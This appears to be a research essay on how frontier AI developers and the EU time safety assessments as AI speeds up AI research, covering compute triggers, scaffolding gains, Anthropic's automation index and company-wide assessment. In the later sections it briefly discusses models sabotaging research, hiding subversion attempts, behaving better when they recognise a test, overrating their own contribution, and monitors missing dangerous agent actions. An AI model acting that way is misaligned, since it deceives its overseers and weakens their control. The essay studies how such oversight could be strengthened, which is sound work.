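To keep the amount of change between assessments constant, a developer has to shorten the interval by the same factor that progress speeds up. A six-month interval becomes three months when the pace doubles and two when it triples. Anthropic's range of three to six months allows for a doubling, but the policy doesn't require the company to use the shorter interval when progress speeds up. Its first two Risk Reports came out about six months apart.

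Delays after an assessment also matter more when progress is faster. In the 113 days between the August report's coverage date and METR's review, effective compute would about double at ninefold annual growth. At 81-fold growth, it would rise to 3.9 times its starting level, almost enough to make the next assessment due under the old rule.

### What Anthropic gained and lost

The calendar is easier to follow because nobody has to estimate effective compute to know that six months have passed, and outsiders can see whether a report is late. A Risk Report also covers more than the old assessments did. It covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models together, as well as internal models that significantly add to the risk, and it has to include any model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic started using such a model between reports, it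 has to explain in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

Anthropic gave up a limit on change that it had set in advance. "Significantly more capable" has no number, so staff can argue about whether each model qualifies, which they could not do with a measured fourfold increase. The 30 days for an internal model also start when the company reaches its conclusion about the risk, which could be some time after researchers begin using the model.

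The reference point for these extra analyses is a weakness too. Anthropic compares a new model with all the models whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in system cards. Since system cards come out with new models, the baseline can rise with each release. In the example of 30% updates, the sixth model would be at 4.8 times the level of the last comprehensively assessed model, but only 1.3 times the level of the model in the latest system card. Anthropic might not count any of the six as significantly more capable, and the total increase would then be picked up only in the next scheduled Risk Report.

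Anthropic could have kept a numerical trigger when it added the new reports. For instance, a Risk Report could be due after six months or after a set rise in the company's capabilities index, whichever came first. If the set rise were 8 points, a report would be due about every six months at the index's earlier pace of 15.5 points a year. At 28.8 points a year, the smaller of Anthropic's two estimates of the faster pace, one would be due every 3.3 months. The index has its own faults, but Anthropic already calculates it for each model.

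### The rules at Google, at OpenAI and in the EU

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI started with numerical triggers and later abandoned them. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's first version, in December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, OpenAI's compute rule would have called for a new round about every 3.8 months, and Google DeepMind's about every 9.8 months.

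The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It sets a schedule for updates and lists changes that also make an update due.

| Policy | Regular assessment | Changes that call for another one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every three to six months | A model significantly more capable or risky than those already analysed |
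| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company | New versions, where Google sees reason to test further |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before the release of each frontier model | Agents that substantially advance the frontier, major changes in how people can use a model, and updates with unexpectedly large gains |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Before release, then at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Material changes that undermine the earlier case for acceptable risk |

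OpenAI's rule covers agents that the company uses only internally, which matters for research automation because a developer can speed up its own research without releasing anything. But an update qualifies only if its capability gain is unexpectedly large. A series of small, expected gains would never meet that condition, however large the total became. Google's discretion over whether to test new versions leaves a similar gap, since assessors may see no particular reason to re-test any single version.

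The EU Code deals better with the accumulation of small changes. Its examples of material change include further post-training, new tools and more computing power when the model runs. Because a company has to ask whether its earlier argument still holds, ten small changes can together make an update due. If nobody notices, the six-month limit still applies, though there is an exception for models that haven't changed. Signatories must also run lighter tests during development, but they choose when, and the Code doesn't require them to test more often when progress accelerates.

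### Why raw training compute is a poor trigger

Regulators often use a simpler measure, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU imposes extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while a US export rule set its threshold at 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

There are good reasons to start with compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute correlates with capability and risk, and that regulators can use it to find the models that deserve a closer look. Casper (2025) adds that a compute threshold lets regulators concentrate on the most advanced models and spare smaller developers. A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

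But using compute to pick out models for scrutiny is different from using it to detect change, because a model can improve a great deal without using more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that kept its training runs the same size would reach a fourfold increase in effective compute in about nine months, while a trigger based on raw compute would register no change.

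In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the company's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). Many used "considerably less", according to the post as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The totals include post-training, so the company had not just moved computation to a later stage.

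In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a writer who had been told by Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model, but that future models would be much bigger. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 also stayed below 10²⁶. If that is right, the time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from about one hour with 3.7 Sonnet to about twelve with Opus 4.6 while both models stayed below that level. Nesov also points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably used more.

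Anthropic's Sam McCandlish concludes that regulators should also consider a model's actual capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to cover more Claude models, and thinks it may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

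Lowering the compute threshold helps only temporarily. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress. A capability that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 3 × 10²⁴ two years later, which is below the lowered threshold. Ordinary models will also keep exceeding that threshold as chips get cheaper. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

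### Why effective compute is hard to measure

Effective compute solves this problem in principle by counting improvements in algorithms. Under Anthropic's definition, a model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well on relevant tasks as the older one would have with four times the training computation. Nobody trains the older model again with that much computation, so researchers have to estimate its performance from smaller training runs. Anthropic called this an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

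Whether a new assessment is due can depend on the size of the runs used to test a change. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A developer that tested the design only on small runs would record a minor change, while one that tested it at full size would need to do a new assessment for that change alone.

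Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that found such effects when comparing the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was equivalent to about 6 times the compute in runs of roughly 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times in runs of 10¹⁷. Extrapolated to the scale at which researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, the advantage was about 91 times. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which would limit the problem because the runs they compare would be of similar size.

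Estimates of the yearly gain also vary widely. Anthropic assumed 2.8-fold in its March 2025 policy, and Ho and colleagues found about sixfold. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests 60-fold, measured by how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. With training compute held constant, these three rates would make an assessment due after about 16, 9 and 4 months. A reader objected that the highest figure would be inflated because later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and to have seen the test questions in training. The author accepted both as important limitations.

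Gains from post-training are even harder to detect. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, before reinforcement learning and other post-training begin. Kaplan describes a closely related measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before those later stages (lower is better). Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. At the index's earlier pace, those ten points represent about eight months of progress. A trigger based only on pretraining would have missed nearly all of it, and only the six-month limit would have made an assessment due.

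Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's index to o3's 149. The opposite error is possible as well. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in measures of capability. (The two companies measure loss on different data, and the index scores come from tests run in different ways, so small differences between models mean little.)

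### Counting compute across related models

Even raw compute becomes ambiguous when developers build new models from old ones. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later continues its training three times, using 10²⁵ each time. No single run reaches 10²⁶, but the latest version has had 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ would apply to that version only if it counted all four runs together.

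Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining in this way, and guesses that Claude Opus 5.0 may have been an earlier checkpoint of the run that produced Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 may have come from an older Opus model that Anthropic trained further on the outputs of the much larger Mythos 5, which is called distillation. These are an outsider's inferences from published curves, but they show why the sum is hard to define. If Opus 4.8 did learn from Mythos 5, some of its ability came from the compute used to train Mythos 5. Leaving out that compute would understate what went into the smaller model, but counting all of it would put every small model distilled from Mythos 5 above the line, including weak ones.

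Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. If the original model is above the EU's 10²⁵ line but the company can't find out its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵.

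This is a much smaller change in raw compute than Anthropic's old trigger required, since adding a third brings the total to 1.33 times the original. But the rule doesn't count better algorithms, so a company could improve a model substantially with a small amount of well-designed reinforcement learning and stay below the limit. Successive modifications could also stay below the limit if each company compares its own work only with the model it received. Two modifications that each add 30% would together raise the total by 69%.

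The one-third rule doesn't apply to a developer that updates its own model. The guidelines count everything the developer does after the large pretraining run as work on the same model, so its duties continue through each update and nobody has to decide when the model has become a new one. For those updates, the EU relies on the six-month limit and the list of material changes in the Code.

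## Gains made between model releases

A developer can speed up its research for months without changing its model. Engineers may write better scaffolding, give agents access to internal code and data, or run more agents at once. Inference, the computation a trained model does each time someone uses it, may get cheaper. Staff learn what they can safely delegate, and teams reorganise their work around agents. Tests of the model would detect only some of these gains.

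| Change | Would a model evaluation detect it? |
| --- | --- |
| Better scaffolding | Yes, if assessors rerun the tests with the new scaffolding |
| Access to internal code and data | Rarely, because most test tasks are self-contained |
| More agents in parallel | Only if several agents may work on the test together |
| Cheaper inference | Only if the test has a fixed budget in money |
| Staff learning to delegate | Only if people take part in the test |
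| Workflows rebuilt around agents | No, because the gain is in how much the whole organisation gets done |

A price cut alone could take a model across the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One way to meet that threshold is for models to be able to replace all the company's research staff at no more than five times the cost. Suppose a model could already do all that work, but at 20 times the cost. If inference became four times cheaper, the model would meet the threshold with no change in its weights or test scores.

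### Converting better tools into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a standard way to compare such gains. It defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, while the extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original run.

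Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's worked example, a fivefold gain is equivalent to almost nine months of progress. But that equivalence holds only for the tasks that the technique improves. A calculator mostly helps a model with arithmetic, whereas five times the training compute makes it better at nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results instead of running their own experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate.

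Some techniques save on training but make the model more expensive to use. One model was trained on carefully cleaned data, then generated many answers to each maths problem and submitted the most common one. The gain exceeded 2,000 on two tests, but each problem cost at least 64 times as much to answer. Cheaper inference makes techniques like this affordable for everyday research, even if nobody invents new ones.

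The 2023 figures are probably a poor guide to what scaffolding would add today. One technique in the survey was to ask a model to think step by step, which reasoning models now do without prompting.

### What scaffolding adds to recent models

In February 2026, METR (2026) measured the effect of scaffolding while keeping the model the same. It normally uses two fairly simple scaffolds. In one, the agent takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In the other, copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before the agent takes the best one. METR compared these with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models.

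The commercial products did no better than METR's own scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. In an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of under an hour with Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold, though on slightly different sets of tasks.

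*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of METR's chart, argues that much of the recent improvement in real work came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models, and that the chart misses it because METR doesn't test models inside those products. METR has run such tests several times since April 2025 and found no gain on its tasks. But the agent works alone in these tests, while people who use the products often check on the agent and correct it. GPT-5 sometimes ended a test in Codex by offering further help, although no user was present. The critique could therefore still be right about everyday work.

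Human feedback can also help an agent finish work that it would leave unfinished on its own. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed automated tests. If a reviewer sends such a change back and the agent fixes it, the company gets more useful work from the same model.

Several agents working together can also do better than one. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 83.7% of questions correctly as a single agent and 86.6% with multiple agents, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. This gain is small, but the score doesn't measure how much more work a team of agents does in a day.

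### Learning to delegate

Users seem to give agents more freedom as the users gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. Most stretches lasted less than a minute, but the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was smooth, whereas it should have jumped with each model release if better models had been the only cause.

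People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many had probably switched from approving each step to watching for mistakes. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This unused ability could speed up research later without a new model. However, Claude Code was also improving and its user base was changing.

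In January 2026, some staff at METR were already getting much more out of Claude Code than others. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven technical staff and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. The person with the largest time saving ran 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5.

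These figures are closer to upper limits on productivity gains than to the gains themselves. The transcripts leave out work that people did without Claude Code. Someone who spends four hours on coding that AI makes four times as fast, and four more in meetings, does only 2.5 times as much overall. People also used Claude Code for things they would otherwise have skipped. For one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of code changes. The study also cannot show that running more agents caused the larger savings, because the most skilled user may have preferred to work that way.

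Some gains also require a company to change its procedures. At Anthropic, agents produced so much code that human review became a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic calculates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, and the computing cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly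 to full-scale models.

Giving a model more access can also produce gains between releases. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an Anthropic engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster. Claude found the cause in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days. Tests on a separate machine could not have shown how much that access helped.

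### Eight times as much code

The best-known evidence of all these changes together is the eightfold rise in the code each Anthropic engineer merges per day. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. It also thinks its research staff somewhat overestimated when they reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview.

Kwa estimated how much more research the extra code represents, assuming that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI helped with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's output then rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research.

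The estimated rise in total output hardly changes if extra code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for them to write eight times as much code. They can spend the time they save on thinking and experiments, and their total output rises 2.75-fold. If extra code is a very good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so each hour needs to be only about four times as productive, and total output rises about threefold.

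AI probably speeds up work on unimportant code more than work on important code. When Kwa allowed for this, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa settled on about 2.5.

The most obvious objection is that AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase would be 4.4-fold and researchers would be about twice as productive. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level in the next two quarters, though newer models did not seem much wordier.

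People may also write code that is barely worth having. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check, which nobody would have done by hand. Epoch AI sees the same problem with estimates of the time AI saves Codex engineers, who would build less, or build differently, without AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.5 times as wordy as before and half of it is nearly worthless, the useful increase is about 2.7-fold, and the square-root rule gives a productivity gain of only 1.6-fold. This objection is stronger than the one about wordiness because there is no public data on how much of the new code is useful.

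Overall research speed rises by less than researchers' productivity. Kwa estimates the overall speed-up with a formula from Greenblatt, similar to Cotra's square-root rule, in which research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55. Productivity gains of 1.6, 2.5 and 2.8 correspond to overall speed-ups of about 1.3, 1.7 and 1.8. Doubling the overall speed would take a productivity gain of 3.5. If AI also made work other than coding 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's productivity gain of 2.8 would become 3.2, for an overall speed-up of about 1.9.

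Output rose 38% between the first and second quarters of 2026, from 5.8 to 8 times the old level. The quarterly totals don't show how much of that rise, if any, came from better models. It could also have come from staff getting more practice with a model they already had, or from more people getting access to it. A developer could find out by recording which model and tools produced each change.

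### Models in use before their release

Developers also use new models before releasing them. Output per engineer at Anthropic more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Kwa associates this jump with Mythos Preview, which the company did not announce until April. Anyone who looked only at public models would have dated the extra research capacity too late.

Policies differ in how well they cover this period. OpenAI's rule covers some agents that the company uses only internally. Google has to test a new frontier model only before its first outside release, and researchers may already be using it by then.

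Anthropic's Risk Reports have to include any unreleased model that it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", but Anthropic defines neither "large-scale" nor "fully autonomous". The agents in the supervision project designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem, and 800 hours is a small amount for a large company. Anthropic could reasonably say that the project did not qualify. It could say the same if each researcher set goals for a hundred agents every morning, even though AI would then be doing almost all of the research.

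The clause also doesn't cover new ways of using existing models. Suppose Anthropic has already analysed a model and later builds tools that let the model do twice as much research. The model isn't new, so the rule that calls for an extra analysis within 30 days might not apply. The next scheduled Risk Report should still include the change, because it has to cover the company's actions as well as its models.

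### Looking three months ahead

One remedy is to assess what a model could do with tools that do not exist yet. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which protections start below the level of capability considered dangerous. In its staff survey on Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead tried a forecast that allowed for three months of modest improvements to scaffolding and tools.

Such a forecast can be wrong because it leaves out a small gain. Suppose AI has made a developer's researchers 2.5 times as productive, and the developer will act at 3.5, where Kwa's formula implies that research runs twice as fast. Its assessors expect better scaffolding, more parallel agents and better delegation to add 10% each over three months. These gains would bring the figure to 3.3 (2.5 × 1.1³), so the model passes. If cheaper inference adds another 10%, the figure reaches 3.7 and the model should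 have failed.

People may also be poor judges of what a new model could do with better tools. METR was especially sceptical of staff estimates when the staff had spent little time with the model. Outside assessors may never see a developer's best tools. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured it that the company had shared any internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR relied on this assurance without verifying it.

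The forecast also covers a limited period. If a developer forecasts three months ahead but publishes its assessments six months apart, no forecast covers the second three months. A forecast of what one model could do with better tools also leaves out the next model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6, so a correct forecast for Opus 4.6 would have been a poor guide to the company's research three months later.

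METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max addressed this last problem by also forecasting OpenAI's future models. METR estimated a range of possible growth rates from past time horizons and projected each six months ahead. It started the projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using similar models before release, and took a result near the top of the range. This gave a worst-case time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026. METR judged that AI with such a horizon was unlikely to make researchers ten times as fast.

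By spring, METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. These measurements show how quickly a competitor could reach what had looked like an extreme case. They do not refute a forecast about OpenAI, because both models were Anthropic's and METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime. The tenfold test was also much less strict than Anthropic's threshold. By Kwa's formula, making researchers ten times as productive would speed up research about 3.5-fold, so a developer could pass METR's test and still have doubled its pace.

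A developer could check its forecasts by keeping an old model available and testing it again three months later with the latest tools. Any improvement would have to come from the tools, since the model would be the same. The developer could also measure the effect of practice by giving the old model and tools to staff who have since learned to work with agents, and comparing their results with those from the first round.

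## Assessing a developer's accumulated automation as a whole

Retesting an old model with new tools shows how much the tools have added, but it leaves out the gains from new models and from practice. A cumulative assessment combines all three because it covers the total change since a fixed starting point, whichever models or tools produced it. It therefore has to examine the developer as a whole.

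### Why the total matters more than any one model

Automated research is dangerous mainly because faster progress leaves less time to build safeguards, whether the speed-up comes from one highly capable model or several less capable ones.

It may also be impossible to divide the speed-up among the models. Suppose one model instantly does four of the ten one-day tasks in the earlier project, and another instantly does a different four. Either model alone cuts the project from ten days to six, a speed-up of 1.67 times. Together they cut it to two days, a speed-up of five times. If the threshold is a speed-up of two times, an assessor who tests each model alone will find that neither crosses it.

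The assessor could instead measure how much each model speeds up the research already under way. The first model would then speed it up by a factor of 1.67 and pass, while the second would speed it up by a further factor of 3 (from six days to two) and fail. But the two models contribute equally, and if they had arrived in the opposite order, the other one would have failed. The fivefold speed-up comes from having both, and the developer could undo most of it by withdrawing either.

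Tests of models working alone also don't measure how much models help people. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A month later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Both results can be right, because METR's estimate includes AI's help to human researchers. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies.

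Judging each model separately still makes sense for some other dangers. A thief who copies a model's weights gets that model without the company's staff, data or computing cluster, so the right protection for the weights depends largely on what that one model could do elsewhere. The danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon also depends largely on what that one model can do.

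### What a developer could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how much research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and how well people supervise the work. It recommends using several together because each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | What the company needs | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Test tasks, computing power and engineers | Tests leave out ambiguous, long-running work |
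| Comparison of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Skilled participants and rules for working with AI | Results depend on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks |
| Staged sabotage, to see if monitoring catches it | A sealed-off copy of the research environment | It doesn't show whether models would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Realistic research scenarios | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
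| Fall in the compute needed for a given score | Results from models trained with different amounts of compute | The cause may have nothing to do with AI assistance |
| Staff surveys on how much AI helps | Regular surveys | Staff misjudge their own gains |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | A list of such decisions and a survey for each | Staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations |
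| How researchers spend their time | Tracking software and privacy rules | Hours don't measure the quality of the work |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Labels for AI-produced work and records of later faults | Reviewers may miss faults |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Monitoring and a definition of subversion | AI may hide attempts, and a misunderstanding may look like one |
| Number and performance of researchers | Personnel records | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
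| Division of compute among activities | Labels for computing jobs | More efficient AI can do the same work with less compute |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Ordinary accounts | Larger training runs also raise the share |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | A list of permissions from every team | Staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without much thought |

Some of these measures are much easier to interpret in pairs. Suppose a company spends $600 million a year on computing for research and $400 million on staff and everything else, so computing takes 60% of the budget. If it doubles its computing bill to pay for a larger training run, the share rises to 75% (1,200 ÷ 1,600) without any new automation. The division of compute would show that training accounted for the increase. If AI agents were taking over research, more of the increase would go to internal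 inference, the computing that the company's own agents use.

Staff numbers are an especially poor warning sign. Chan and colleagues point out that human labour can become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes the remaining human work more productive. A company could therefore still be hiring researchers shortly before it stopped needing them.

Most of the measures are also relevant to what the paper calls the "oversight gap", the difference between how much supervision the research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by doing routine jobs for reviewers. If AI takes part in more decisions about training runs while the defects in its work also increase, the gap is probably widening. The gap could widen even if progress stayed steady, a case that Anthropic's current test for dramatic acceleration excludes.

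### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing measurements of this kind about itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based the first measurement on about 15,000 model-development tasks drawn from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

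The levels come from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (Ho, 2026), which proposed a new way to track research automation. O*NET is a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. In between, AI first assists, then collaborates, then leads. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise.

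Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research work in February 2026 and about 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work that month, but none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

Claude did most of the rating, so any mistakes it makes about its own importance could distort the index. Using a separate model as judge helps only if the two don't share that bias. Owen and Bye warn in their article's subtitle that AI will claim it can automate AI research before it can. Anthropic could test for such a bias by having people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers. It would also need to keep the same judge from one survey to the next, or re-rate old tasks with the new one. Otherwise, a more generous judge could raise the index even if the work hadn't changed.

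The size of the increase also depends on where the levels are divided. In February, Claude may already have been doing most of the work on many tasks, with people making a few decisions. A modest improvement could then have moved all those tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argues that the fraction of work AI does is a nearly useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. Suppose AI leads one of a company's 100 tasks. Agents then make it easy to run 34 extra experiments that people would not otherwise have run, and AI leads all 34. Its share rises from 1% to 26% (35 ÷ 134), although people still do the other 99 tasks as before. Some of Anthropic's increase could be of this kind, though probably not all of it, given how widely Claude collaborates.

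The index also does not measure the speed of research. If Claude had fully automated 26% of equally sized, sequential tasks and done them instantly, without helping on the rest, Amdahl's law implies that research labour would have sped up by a factor of 1.35. Help with the remaining tasks would raise that figure, while time spent supervising Claude would lower it. A developer therefore needs to measure its pace of progress separately, as METR did.

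Anthropic's oversight figures are hard to interpret for a different reason. 凤凰网 reports that one monitoring system, which checks agents' actions before they happen, blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion actions it checked in August. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and a person reviews roughly 50 of those. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses most of their dangerous attempts. Staging sabotage would help testers distinguish the two, because they would know how many attempts they had made.

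The compute figures covered only the week of July 13 to 20, and the split could differ considerably in a week when a large training run had just started or finished. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety research's share of compute doesn't directly measure the effort that goes into it.

### Assessments of whole companies

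METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, had already proposed periodic assessments of the risk of losing control of AI systems, treating each company "as an entity". METR planned to combine these into public assessments of the whole industry. It would draw on tests of the most advanced models, AI's real-world effects, extrapolation from trends and information requested from the companies.

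An industry-wide assessment could add up the companies' contributions to the danger, even when each company regards its own as negligible. METR can only do this if the companies cooperate, though several have shown some willingness. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in earlier pilot risk assessments.

Anthropic had also started to assess several models together. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, used inside or outside the company. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, and that this conclusion would also apply to future models within a specified scope. This avoids repeating the analysis for every small update, but the scope has to be defined relative to the models originally assessed, or it becomes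 another rolling baseline.

Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports also cover several models together, but a report can do this without assessing their combined effect. For example, Anthropic could evaluate five models separately and report that each is below the threshold. To assess the combined effect, it has to estimate how fast its research is going with all the models and tools in use, which its acceleration test requires.

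### Objections to a company-wide threshold

One objection to using a total is that it shows change only after it has happened. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures have this weakness, and that there may be less time to respond by the time the numbers look worrying. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which would give little warning to a team whose security project takes a year.

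The best reply is to treat the threshold as crossed when a developer is expected to reach it, as well as when it is observed to have done so, as Anthropic did in November. If a developer's acceleration factor is 1.5 and rising by 0.1 a month, it will reach the threshold of 2 in five months. If its safeguards take six months to build, the developer has to start now, even though it is still well below the threshold. Model tests can help by showing what work AI may soon take over, although it is hard to predict real automation from test scores.

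A forecast based on trends could still fail when automation is nearly complete. AI might do almost all of a developer's research while one human task, such as setting the direction, limits the pace of the work. Chan and colleagues warn that automating this last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing measures of automation. Assessors therefore need to know which tasks still depend on people, as well as the overall percentage automated.

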